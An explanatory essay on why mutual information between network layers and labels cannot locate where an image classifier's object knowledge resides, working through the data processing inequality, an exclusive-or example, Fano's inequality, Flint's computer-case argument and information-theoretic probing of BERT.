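# Why Shannon information cannot locate where a classifier's object knowledge resides

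## The question and the quantities it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns the name of an object, such as a cat, a bicycle or a traffic light. Most classifiers are artificial neural networks. They pass the pixel values through a series of computing stages, called layers, and the last layer gives a score to each object class. A good network usually classifies even photographs it was not trained on correctly, so people naturally credit it with some knowledge of what the objects look like and ask where in the network that knowledge resides. The answer could also help an engineer who wants to repair a recurring mistake or reuse part of a trained network for another task.

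Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It can be applied to both pixels and layers without a theory of vision, so it seems suited to finding where a classifier's object knowledge resides. Whether it can do so depends on exactly what the network is and what mutual information measures.

### A classifier as a chain

The unit is the smallest working part of a network. Stanford University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* describes a unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a number called the bias, and passing the total through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a set of units, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) writes the step from one layer to the next as T_k = σ_k(W_k T_{k−1}), where T_k is the list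 of activations at layer k, W_k is the table of weights, and σ_k is the nonlinear function.

The formula contains two sorts of numbers, weights and activations, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. Training sets the weights (a term that here includes the biases), which then stay the same for every image. The network computes new activations for each image it processes. If the computer is switched off between two images, only the weights remain, stored on disk.

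For a statistical treatment, let X be the image, drawn at random from some population of images, and let Y be its label, the class of the object in it. The class that the network itself outputs is Ŷ. These variables form a chain:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ

This is a Markov chain because each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The label comes first, even though the network is supposed to produce it, because the network has access to the true label only through the image. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* adds the condition that the chain holds given the weights. Training involves chance, so the weights are also random until it ends. Once the weights are fixed, only the image still varies if the network has no randomness of its own.

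Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and feed them into a later one. A full layer T consists of all the activations at one depth, including those carried by skip connections, so everything later in the network is computed from T alone. If T left out a skip connection, later layers could depend on the image through activations outside T, and the chain would no longer hold.

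Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat each whole layer as a single random variable and count two layers as equivalent if an invertible transformation turns one into the other, even if their individual units encode entirely different features. They argue that training can reach a vast number of different networks that perform about equally well, and conclude that interpreting a single unit is practically meaningless. That claim is too strong to assume at the start of an inquiry into location. The candidates here are therefore components of any size, where a component is any part of the network whose activations can be read. It may be a single unit, a full layer, or a channel (a grid of units that apply the same weights at every position in the image). In a transformer, it may also be an attention head, which combines activations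 from different positions, or a patch token, the activations that belong to one small square of the image.

### What it would take to locate knowledge with a number

Suppose a measure gives each component of a classifier a score for object knowledge. It can locate that knowledge only if it can score some component higher than the others.

The measure must also be able to score some component above the raw pixels. The pixels exist before the network computes anything, so if they score as high as the best layer, the score cannot be measuring what the network contributes. Equating that score with object knowledge would imply that the image file contains as much object knowledge as any layer. In this report, a localizing measure is one that can meet both requirements. It need not find a peak in every network, since a badly trained network may not have a meaningful one.

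The pixels are the first list of numbers in the network's computation, so exempting them from a measure that applies to every later list requires a reason. For some purposes, though, a researcher may reasonably want only to rank the layers against each other, without caring how the input would rank.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The quantities come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He asked how uncertain someone is about an outcome when the probabilities are all that this person knows, and he set three requirements on an answer. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, more of them should mean more uncertainty. And if one breaks a choice into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties at each step. Only one formula satisfies all three, up to the choice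 of unit:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

This is the entropy of Y. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with ten equally common classes has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

Unequal probabilities bring the figure down. Toss two fair coins and let A equal 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise. Then A is 1 with probability 1/4, and

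H(A) = ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¾ · log₂ (4/3) = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits,

the value that *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives for the same case. It is less than a full bit because a bet on 0 wins three times out of four.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after learning another. Let C be the first coin. If C lands tails, A is 0 and no uncertainty remains. If C lands heads, A depends only on the second coin, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Each case occurs half the time, so H(A|C) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits.

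Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;C) = H(A) − H(A|C) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) gives the same figure for the mutual information between one fair bit and its AND with another. Mutual information is symmetric, so the first coin carries as much information about A as A does about the first coin. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

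These guarantees hold only on average. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a particular outcome can leave an observer more uncertain than before. In the coin example, the uncertainty about A rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit when C lands heads. Mutual information between a layer and the label therefore describes a whole population of images and does not measure how much the layer's activations for one photograph reveal about the object in it.

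The formulas contain only probabilities. Shannon deliberately left out the meaning of messages because it was irrelevant to the engineering problem of designing a system that could handle any message from a given set. The formulas also leave out computational effort. If a component's activations determine the label, the remaining uncertainty is zero, even if computing the label from them would take a century. Mutual information thus describes what is available to an observer without computational limits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that when a rule assigns labels deterministically to a finite set of inputs, randomly reshuffling those inputs leaves the mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

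### Two pixels and an exclusive-or

This report uses one example throughout, small enough to work out by hand. The image has two pixels, X₁ and X₂. Each is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, independently of the other. The label Y is 1 if exactly one pixel is white and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). The network has a single hidden layer T, between the input and the output, with two units. One computes OR (whether at least one pixel is white) and the other computes AND (whether both are).

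| Image (X₁, X₂) | Probability | OR unit | AND unit | Label Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yang (2025) notes in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* that one perceptron can compute OR and another can compute AND. A perceptron is a unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is above zero, and outputs 0 otherwise. In one set of weights that works, each hidden unit gives both pixels a weight of 1, with a bias of −0.5 for OR and −1.5 for AND. The output unit gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5. These nine numbers are the network's only weights, and they are the same in every row of the table. The hidden layer's activations are the entries in the OR and AND columns, which change from row to row. The output Ŷ agrees with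 Y on all four images.

The label is 1 for two of the four equally likely images, so its Shannon entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. Both pixels together determine the label, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

A single pixel provides no information about the label on its own. If X₁ is black, the label equals X₂, and if X₁ is white, the label is the opposite of X₂. Either way, the label is still a fair coin flip, so H(Y|X₁) = 1 bit and I(X₁;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. By symmetry, I(X₂;Y) is also 0. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) works through the same case with two coin flips and even starting odds on the target. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call the exclusive-or the canonical example of synergistic information, which is information that a whole provides but none of its single parts does. A search for knowledge that scored each pixel separately and added the scores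 would therefore find 0 bits, even though the whole image determines the label completely.

In the hidden layer, the pair (OR, AND) takes three values. The values (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur only with label 0, and (1, 0) occurs only with label 1. The pair therefore determines the label, so H(Y|T) = 0 and I(T;Y) = 1 bit.

The image and the hidden layer therefore each carry 1 bit of information about the label, but the label is much easier to read from the hidden layer. OR minus AND equals Y in every row, so a weighted sum of the hidden units gives the label, whereas no weighted sum of the two pixels does, whatever the threshold. *The XOR Problem* describes exclusive-or as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, and *Breaking Through* describes hidden units as adding a new coordinate system in which the classes become separable.

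Because this example is so small, every value in it is exact. For networks of ordinary size, mutual information has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can break rules that the true values obey. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, reports a network whose fourth layer appeared to carry more information about the input than its third throughout training. The data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information, rules this out for the true values. The estimates came from sorting activations into bins, and the third layer had fewer units than the fourth, so it had fewer ways to spread its inputs over different bins. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby kept their experiments small for a related reason. They used 4,096 equally likely inputs, few enough to go through one by one, but they still had to sort each unit's activation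 into 30 intervals.

The label in the example is an exact function of the pixels, but a real photograph can be too dark or blurred to determine what it shows, and I(X;Y) is then less than H(Y). This noise doesn't affect the relationship between the image and the hidden layer, or the disagreement over how to interpret that relationship.

Anyone who thinks the hidden layer still has something the pixels lack must say what it is. If knowledge means the information a part contains, the hidden layer has nothing extra, because both contain the same single bit. If it means the information someone can extract, we also have to specify who is extracting it and how, which measures of usable information try to do. Knowledge might instead depend on how the network uses the activations, since a component could carry the label without affecting anything later in the network. Or the knowledge may lie in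 the nine weights, which were fixed before any image arrived, rather than in the activations.

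## Why no part of a classifier carries more label information than the image

The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network carries 1 bit of information about the label, as much as the two pixels. No choice of weights could have made it carry more, because the data processing inequality applies to every part of every network, however well or badly it was trained. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that no function can turn raw pixels into features that have more mutual information with the label. Mutual information therefore cannot locate a classifier's object knowledge, because no component can score above the pixels. The scores of full layers are also close together, and in some networks they are identical.

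### The proof

The proof needs one more quantity. The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|T) is what X adds about Y for someone who already knows T:

I(Y;X|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T)

It is an average of ordinary mutual informations, one for each value of T, so it is never negative. The chain rule, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives from the corresponding rule for entropy, splits the information in a pair of variables into what one of them gives alone and what the other then adds. Since either variable can come first, the pair (X,T) has two expansions:

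I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X)

I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

Now let T be any list of numbers that the network computes from the image. Someone who has the image can compute T as well, so T adds nothing, and I(Y;T|X) = 0. Setting the two expansions equal gives

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Xie gives the same proof in the Duke University lecture notes *Data-processing, Fano* and summarizes the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

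The two sides are equal exactly when I(Y;X|T) = 0, meaning that someone who knows T would learn nothing more about the label from the image. Statisticians call such a T a sufficient statistic. The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network is one. If OR is 1 and AND is 0, the image may be (0, 1) or (1, 0), but the label is 1 either way. The AND unit alone is not sufficient, because when it is 0, three images remain possible and two of them have label 1, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the label. AND is 0 three times out of four, so H(Y|AND) = ¾ · 0.918 = 0.689 bits and I(AND;Y) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. The pixels would add the remaining 0.689 bits, for a total of the 1 bit in the image.

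Grünwald and Vitányi explain without algebra why a computation cannot increase mutual information. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, which don't change if the computation renames values one-to-one. If the computation merges values, it removes distinctions between them, so mutual information can only fall or stay the same.

The theorem also covers networks that make random choices while they run, provided that those choices are independent of the label given the image. The weights were trained on labelled images, so they surely depend on the training labels, but they are constants in the proof. Whether the knowledge lies in the weights is a question about different random variables.

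### Comparing components and comparing layers

Every component of a classifier is a function of the image, so none can have more mutual information with the label than the image does, I(X;Y). Mutual information can still rank components below that limit, and a unit can score higher than a single pixel. In the exclusive-or network, each pixel scores 0 bits, the OR and AND units score 0.311 bits each, and the two units together score 1 bit.

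Ranking components by label information favours larger ones. Adding an activation to a component cannot lower its information, so no component scores higher than a larger one that contains it. A search for the highest score would end with the largest component available, and the complete image would still carry at least as much label information.

Comparing one layer with the next requires the additional assumption that the network computes the later layer, T₂, from the earlier layer, T₁, alone. The same proof then works with T₁ in place of the image, so I(T₂;Y) ≤ I(T₁;Y). *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies this inequality at every stage of a multilayer perceptron, where each layer feeds only the next, and concludes that information about the target declines from layer to layer. The inequality shows only that the information never increases, so it may also stay the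 same.

With skip connections, the result depends on what one counts as a layer. A network can also compute exclusive-or with a single hidden unit, AND, and a skip connection that carries both pixels directly to the output. The output unit adds the pixels, subtracts twice the AND unit's value and applies a threshold of 0.5. The AND unit alone carries 0.311 bits about the label and the output carries 1 bit, so the last step appears to create information. But the full layer includes the two skipped pixels as well as the AND unit, and it carries 1 bit. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) notes that a residual connection into a layer raises that layer's information about both image and label.

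Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, measured the effect in a U-Net trained to mark which pixels of an image belong to cell nuclei. Its 23 layers shrink the image towards the middle and enlarge it again, and four skip connections carry early activations across to late layers. Lee and Bajić sorted the output masks into 64 clusters and estimated how much information each layer carried about a mask's cluster. The first two layers reached about 3 bits within a few passes through the training data. After 10,000 passes, layer 11, just past the narrowest point, had only about 1.5 bits, while layers 17 and 20 had about 3. The later layers got the extra information from the skip connections, which carried it around the middle of the network, rather than creating it themselves.

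These estimates were still useful. They had already reached their maximum at layer 17, so Lee and Bajić predicted that the skip connection into layer 20 was superfluous, and a U-Net trained without it did as well as the original. A U-Net without three of the four connections never matched the original. Mutual information can evidently help an engineer find where one stream of a network has lost information. It would be an odd guide to where knowledge resides, because the layers with the highest scores include the two nearest the pixels, where the least processing has happened.

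### Layers that can be undone

A layer is invertible if its output determines its input exactly. The inequality then applies in both directions. Computing T from X cannot add label information, and neither can computing X back from T, so

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

with no loss at all. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* lists this as a general property of one-to-one functions. For a classifier, the function has to be one-to-one only on the images that can actually occur.

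Some successful designs come close to preserving all the information in their input. A residual block takes an input x and outputs x + L(x), where L(x) is what its layers compute from x. According to *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018), such a block has an inverse whenever the operator norm of L is below 1, which means roughly that L brings any two inputs closer together. The paper reports norms below 1 at every intermediate layer tested. i-RevNet, an image classifier with invertible intermediate layers, performs well without losing any information before its final stage.

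*Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* (2020) proves that a network that is not invertible loses information about the image. The lost information need not be about the label. For example, the exclusive-or network gives the images (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden activations, so its hidden layer carries only 1.5 of the image's 2 bits, but it still carries the full bit about the label.

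Estimates from samples do not always satisfy the exact equality. One common estimator, which Lee and Bajić also used, in effect adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to each activation. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* points out that scaling down a layer's activations has the same effect on this estimator as adding more noise. Halving every activation is invertible, so it leaves the true label information unchanged, but it can lower the estimate. A gap between two layers in a published plot may therefore be due only to the scale of their activations.

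### The network's own answer

One might object that the true label is the wrong target. It is a fact about the world, and a network's knowledge, mistaken beliefs included, ought to show in the answers it gives. But replacing Y with the output Ŷ removes even the small differences that remained. The network computes Ŷ from any full layer T, so someone who knows T has no uncertainty left about Ŷ:

I(T;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|T) = H(Ŷ)

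The pixels determine Ŷ too, so their score is also H(Ŷ), whether or not the predictions are correct. If the network predicts each of 1,000 classes equally often, the score is 9.97 bits at the pixels and at every layer, and if it predicts "cat" for every image, the score is 0 throughout.

Lee and Bajić derive an ordering that seems to contradict this. They place the output Ŷ at the end of the chain and conclude that information about it can only rise or stay level with depth: I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(T₁;Ŷ) ≤ I(T₂;Ŷ), and so on. The ordering is correct, but if the network makes no random choices as it runs, every one of these inequalities is an equality between full layers. Suppose instead that a network ignores the image and picks a class by rolling dice. The pixels then carry no information about the output, while the layer that stores the roll carries H(Ŷ), all of which is information about the dice.

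### How much room the true label leaves

For true labels the profile need not be perfectly flat. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write out the whole chain from the image to the output, and use the ratio I(Ŷ;Y)/I(X;Y) as the share of the relevant information that the network captures. Every full layer lies between the two ends:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Fano's inequality, which relates a predictor's error rate to the uncertainty it leaves, limits how far apart the ends can be. Suppose someone knows the network's answer and wants the true label. This person can first ask whether the answer is right. With an error rate of p, that question has an entropy of h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. If the answer is right, nothing remains to be found out. If it is wrong, which happens with probability p, the other C − 1 classes remain, and the uncertainty among them is at most log₂(C − 1) bits.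 Hence

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(C − 1)

With 1,000 equally common classes, the label's entropy is log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits. If a network is right 90% of the time, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about the label that remains given the output to 0.469 + 0.1 · 9.964 = 1.47 bits. The output therefore carries at least 9.97 − 1.47 = 8.50 bits about the true label. The pixels cannot carry more than 9.97 bits, so the label information in every full layer, from first to last, lies within a range of about 1.47 bits, or 15% of the label's entropy.

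| Accuracy on 1,000 balanced classes | Output carries at least (bits) | Full layers differ by at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.98 | 5.98 |
| 75% | 6.66 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 8.50 | 1.47 |
| 99% | 9.79 | 0.18 |

The band narrows as the classifier improves, so the measure can vary least between layers in the networks with the most knowledge to find. The band is probably even narrower in practice, because the bound assumes that mistakes spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, whereas real classifiers tend to confuse similar things. If each answer left only ten lookalikes as possible alternatives, at most 0.469 + 0.1 · log₂ 10 = 0.80 bits of uncertainty about the label would remain. Photographs too blurred to determine the label would also lower the upper end of the band.

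The remaining variation is also the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge built up with depth, since the earliest layers have the highest scores. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) concludes that when the image determines the label, the layers of a classifier with low error cannot show a strict trade-off between compressing the image and predicting the label, because they hardly differ in how well they predict it.

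### An untrained network scores the same

The band is narrow because the classifier is accurate. An untrained network is right about once in 1,000 tries, so its output carries almost no information about the true label, and Fano's inequality sets no useful lower limit on the label information in its layers. Those layers could still carry a lot of it, so training would not necessarily increase the amount.

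The layers of an untrained network can carry as much label information as those of a trained one. Suppose a network has invertible layers followed by a last step that picks a class, and all its weights are random. Every layer before the last step carries exactly I(X;Y), and still does after training that keeps the layers invertible. If the images determine the label, this is 9.97 bits at each layer, both before and after training. Only the output's label information changes, rising from nearly 0 bits to at least 8.50 if the trained network reaches 90% accuracy. The amount of label information in the layers therefore doesn't measure what they learned.

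In the two-pixel example, a unit with weights of 0.3 and 0.8, chosen without regard to the label, can output the weighted sum of the pixels with no threshold. Its outputs for the four images are 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1. Because these values all differ, the output determines the image and therefore the label, so the unit carries 1 bit of label information. The OR unit, which the working network depends on, carries 0.311 bits. By this measure, the arbitrary unit has about three times as much object knowledge as the OR unit.

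The same thing happens at larger sizes. If a unit's weights are drawn at random from a continuous range, any finite set of distinct images will almost surely produce distinct sums, and a strictly increasing nonlinear function keeps them distinct. An observer might need a table with an entry for every image to read the label from such a unit, but the formula for Shannon information does not include the size of that table.

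Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks and found that the layers' information about the label rose early in training, but this rise depends on their having binned the activations before measuring. Their units used the hyperbolic tangent, which is strictly increasing, so with exact activations even the untrained layers should almost surely have kept all the inputs apart, and with them all the information about the label. Training made the label detectable at the resolution of the bins. That may well be a real achievement, but the resolution limits only what the observer can distinguish.

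### Better classification from the same information

Engineers routinely process images before classifying them, for instance by removing noise, and often get better results, although one reading of the theorem implies that such processing should be pointless. *Data Processing Inequality and Unsurprising Implications*, a blog post on computer vision, describes a hypothetical colleague who wants to find pedestrians in ordinary photographs and plans to first predict a thermal image from each one, because people stand out better in thermal images. The post treats the plan as a mistake, since the predicted thermal image can contain no information about pedestrians that the photograph lacks.

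Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that, with two classes, no processing can lower the error of the ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier class. They also model a classifier that has to learn from a finite number of examples. The data of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from N training examples per class and assigns a new case to the nearer estimated centre. The processing step, which can be learned from unlabelled examples, projects the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the distance between the true centres. By their approximation, this step reduces the error for every finite N when both classes have equally many examples.

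With 1,000 dimensions, ten examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 30%, which falls to about 10% after projection to 100 dimensions. The projection changes neither the label information nor the ideal classifier's error of 2.3%, because it keeps the one direction in which the classes differ. The 900 dimensions it removes contain only noise, which would have made the estimates of the centres less accurate. Turgeman and Tirer also tested denoising and learned encodings with practical deep classifiers and found trends consistent with the theory. So the colleague's plan might work if enough is known about thermal images in general to make the prediction helpful.

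### The computer and its case

The difficulty is not specific to neural networks. In 2021 Alex Flint asked how one could test whether knowledge is accumulating in a region of space, without assuming which parts of the world are computers or agents. One candidate was the mutual information between the region and its surroundings.

Flint imagined a shipping container with an object somewhere inside it and a computer with a camera. The computer scans the container, finds the object and records its position in memory. Over many repeats with the object in different places, the computer's state comes to depend on the object's position, and the mutual information between the two rises. Mutual information correctly captures this dependence, even if nobody knows how the computer encodes positions.

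But the light that reaches the camera also reaches everything else within sight of the object, including the computer's case. Photons that strike the case may excite electrons or break chemical bonds, and over time these changes leave an imprint that depends on the object's position. The case therefore also has high mutual information with the object's position, but few people would say that it knows where the object is. Flint also described a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw up a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer seems to be learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself equals its entropy at every point in the process, and the same is true of a rock. He concluded that accumulating information seems necessary but not sufficient for accumulating knowledge, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the information is useful and accessible.

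The pixels in a classifier correspond to the case in Flint's story, but the argument is stronger for the classifier. The pixels provably hold at least as much label information as any layer, while the case might hold less information than the computer's memory.

Some readers doubted that the case holds the information at all. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that the answer depends on what one assumes about other influences on the case. He compared it to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key by exclusive-or. Without the key, the encrypted text carries no information about the message. Similarly, if stray light and heat disturb the case unpredictably, its state may carry no information about the object. The two-pixel image also uses exclusive-or, with one pixel as the key. Varma granted that someone who knew the background influences well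 would be right to say that the imprint accumulates knowledge, as photographic film does. Another commenter expected that a coarser measurement would miss the information in the case, because it consists of very subtle physical differences, but would still detect the contents of the computer's memory.

Noise removes the information completely only under strict conditions. Suppose each spot on the case records one bit about the object, and the background flips that bit 40% of the time. One spot carries only 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits. But if the flips are independent, a majority vote over 1,001 spots is almost always right, so the case as a whole carries nearly the full bit. Removing all the information takes something like a one-time pad, which flips each bit half the time, or a disturbance that all the spots share. Coarse measurement is the more convincing reply, because it prevents anyone from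 reading the spots.

The reply has some force when applied to a classifier. Suppose that whoever reads the exclusive-or network gets each value wrong 10% of the time, independently. The two pixels then give the wrong label in 18% of cases and carry 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits, while the output unit carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. The output can carry more label information than the image here without violating the theorem, because the network computed it from the clean pixels, not the noisy reading. But this advantage depends on the kind and amount of noise assumed, and it disappears when there is no noise. A stored image also differs from a computer case in that its values are exact and easy to read. People can recognise a cat in a grainy photograph, so noise mild enough to leave the layers legible would probably leave much of the label information in the pixels as well.

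Another commenter kept the definition that Flint had rejected, and suggested that knowledge is, at the most basic level, mutual information.

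## The defence of Shannon information: a sound measure asked the wrong question

Anyone who equates knowledge with mutual information has to accept that the computer's case has some knowledge, and some of Flint's readers did accept this. In reply to *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the first post in Flint's series, a reader writing as duck_master said that mutual information with the environment is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world. A rock orbiting the Earth picks up traces of human affairs in its subatomic structure, so by this definition it knows about them. duck_master used a separate term, actionable knowledge, for a representation so simple that an agent can act on it with little effort. Flint agreed that someone could in principle extract knowledge from the rock, but he doubted that simplicity alone makes knowledge actionable.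 Marks carved in wood to record the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but they don't offer what a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does, even one stored as a PDF file.

The commenter who wanted to start from "knowledge is just mutual information" added that information is accessible, relative to some goal, if it makes its holder better at reaching that goal. Flint liked the simple starting point but replied that somebody would then have to say what a goal is. Both defenders left mutual information unchanged and treated access as a separate concept, which neither fully defined. A theorem in a study of language models leads to much the same division.

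### The best probe gives the best estimate

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers depend on the whole sentence, so "love" gets one embedding in "love is blind", where it is a noun, and another where it is a verb. To find out what embeddings contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a label such as the part of speech from the embedding alone. Many preferred simple probes because they feared a powerful one would learn the task by itself and reveal nothing about the embedding.

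Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information an embedding holds about the label, the quantity to estimate is I(T;Y), where T is now the embedding and Y the part of speech. A probe gives every possible label a probability. Its loss L is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. Even the best possible probe has an average loss of H(Y|T), and any other probe exceeds that by an amount D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It follows that

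H(Y) − L = I(T;Y) − D

A researcher can calculate the left side from data. Since D is never negative, the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. The old worry also no longer applies, because a probe that sees only the embedding can't predict new cases well unless the embedding carries the information.

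In the two-pixel example, a probe that converts a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability can do no better than answer 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit, so it estimates that the pixels carry 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the label. A probe with a hidden layer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so its estimate can approach the full 1 bit. By the standard of Pimentel and colleagues, the first probe is a poor tool for measuring this information.

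They then assume that BERT never gives the same embedding to words in two different sentences or positions. The assumption is mild, since there are countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, and an exact coincidence would be infinitely unlikely. If it holds, the embeddings determine the sentence, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions, as it does for an invertible layer. The embeddings then carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, under their definition, searching for syntax in embeddings is nonsensical, because everyone knows the answer beforehand.

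BERT may still make syntax easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues treat ease of extraction as a separate notion and warn that the number of layers in a probe does not measure it, since a single hidden layer with enough units can represent any function. They do not define ease of extraction rigorously, but they recommend that future work do so.

### Gain over a control

Instead they ask how much an embedding adds to something simpler. A control function c discards part of the embedding, and the gain is the information lost with it:

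gain = I(T;Y) − I(c(T);Y) = I(T;Y|c(T))

Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep a word's identity and discard its context. One replaces the word with its fastText embedding, a fixed vector learned from data. The other uses a one-hot code, which only gives each word its own position in a list. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with up to several layers and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They did this in eleven languages for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

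| Task | Label entropy (bits) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Part of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |

For parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five languages, the largest being 0.27 bits in Korean. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, but the largest was 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the label's entropy. Most of the information a probe needs for these tasks is evidently in the word itself.

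In the Turkish row, the gain is −0.13 bits, meaning that the probe left less uncertainty with fastText than with BERT. A true gain cannot be negative, because a control function cannot add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such values to the difficulty of training a probe on a finite dataset. The Tamil row is stronger evidence of the same problem. As long as every word has its own entry, fastText and the one-hot code both identify the word and therefore carry exactly the same information about the label. Their estimates still differ by 1.10 bits, which can only reflect how much a probe learned from about 6,300 training words in each format. The experiment was designed to measure information, but it seems to have also measured how easily a probe could extract it.

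With perfect probes, the gain would be the amount of information the rest of the sentence adds once the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this is a fact about the language, not about BERT. The same is true of a classifier. If the control keeps only the AND unit of the exclusive-or network, the gain is 0.689 bits whether we probe the hidden layer or the two pixels.

### Whether an image network keeps its inputs apart

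The uniqueness assumption is less secure for images. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many also use pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring activations with their maximum or average. Pooling by maximum turns both (3, 1) and (3, 2) into 3. The number of available real values doesn't rule out such coincidences, because ReLU gives exactly zero for every negative input.

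A network's design can guarantee that two different images produce the same activations. Suppose a network applies the same weights at every position, wraps around at the image's edges, and finally averages each channel over all positions. An image and a shifted copy of it then produce the same final activations, whatever the weights are.

Even so, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* argues that most networks keep all the inputs in a dataset distinct for almost every choice of weights, because a dataset is tiny compared with the space of possible images and most activation functions are strictly increasing over part of their range. The review cites a network with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. Its layers still separated nearly all the images when the researchers sorted each activation into just two bins.

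The general claim is too strong for narrow ReLU layers. A single ReLU unit with two negative weights and no bias outputs zero for all four two-pixel images, and negative weights are not unusual. In a wide layer, the units that could distinguish two images are much less likely to all output zero for both.

The defence of mutual information does not require every image to keep a unique representation. A layer loses label information only if it merges images whose labels, or label probabilities, differ. The exclusive-or network merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) without losing label information, and an image network can do the same with a picture of a cat and a copy shifted to the left. Fano's inequality implies that an accurate classifier cannot merge many images of different classes before its last layer. For image networks, then, "exactly as much information" becomes "nearly as much", which changes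 the argument little.

### Why the estimates rise with depth

Published curves of estimated label information often rise from layer to layer, although the true label information of full layers cannot. A probe's estimate equals I(T;Y) − D, and I(T;Y) stays level or falls. If the estimate rises by half a bit between two layers, D must therefore have fallen by at least half a bit. The later layer contains nothing new about the label, but its format suits the probe better.

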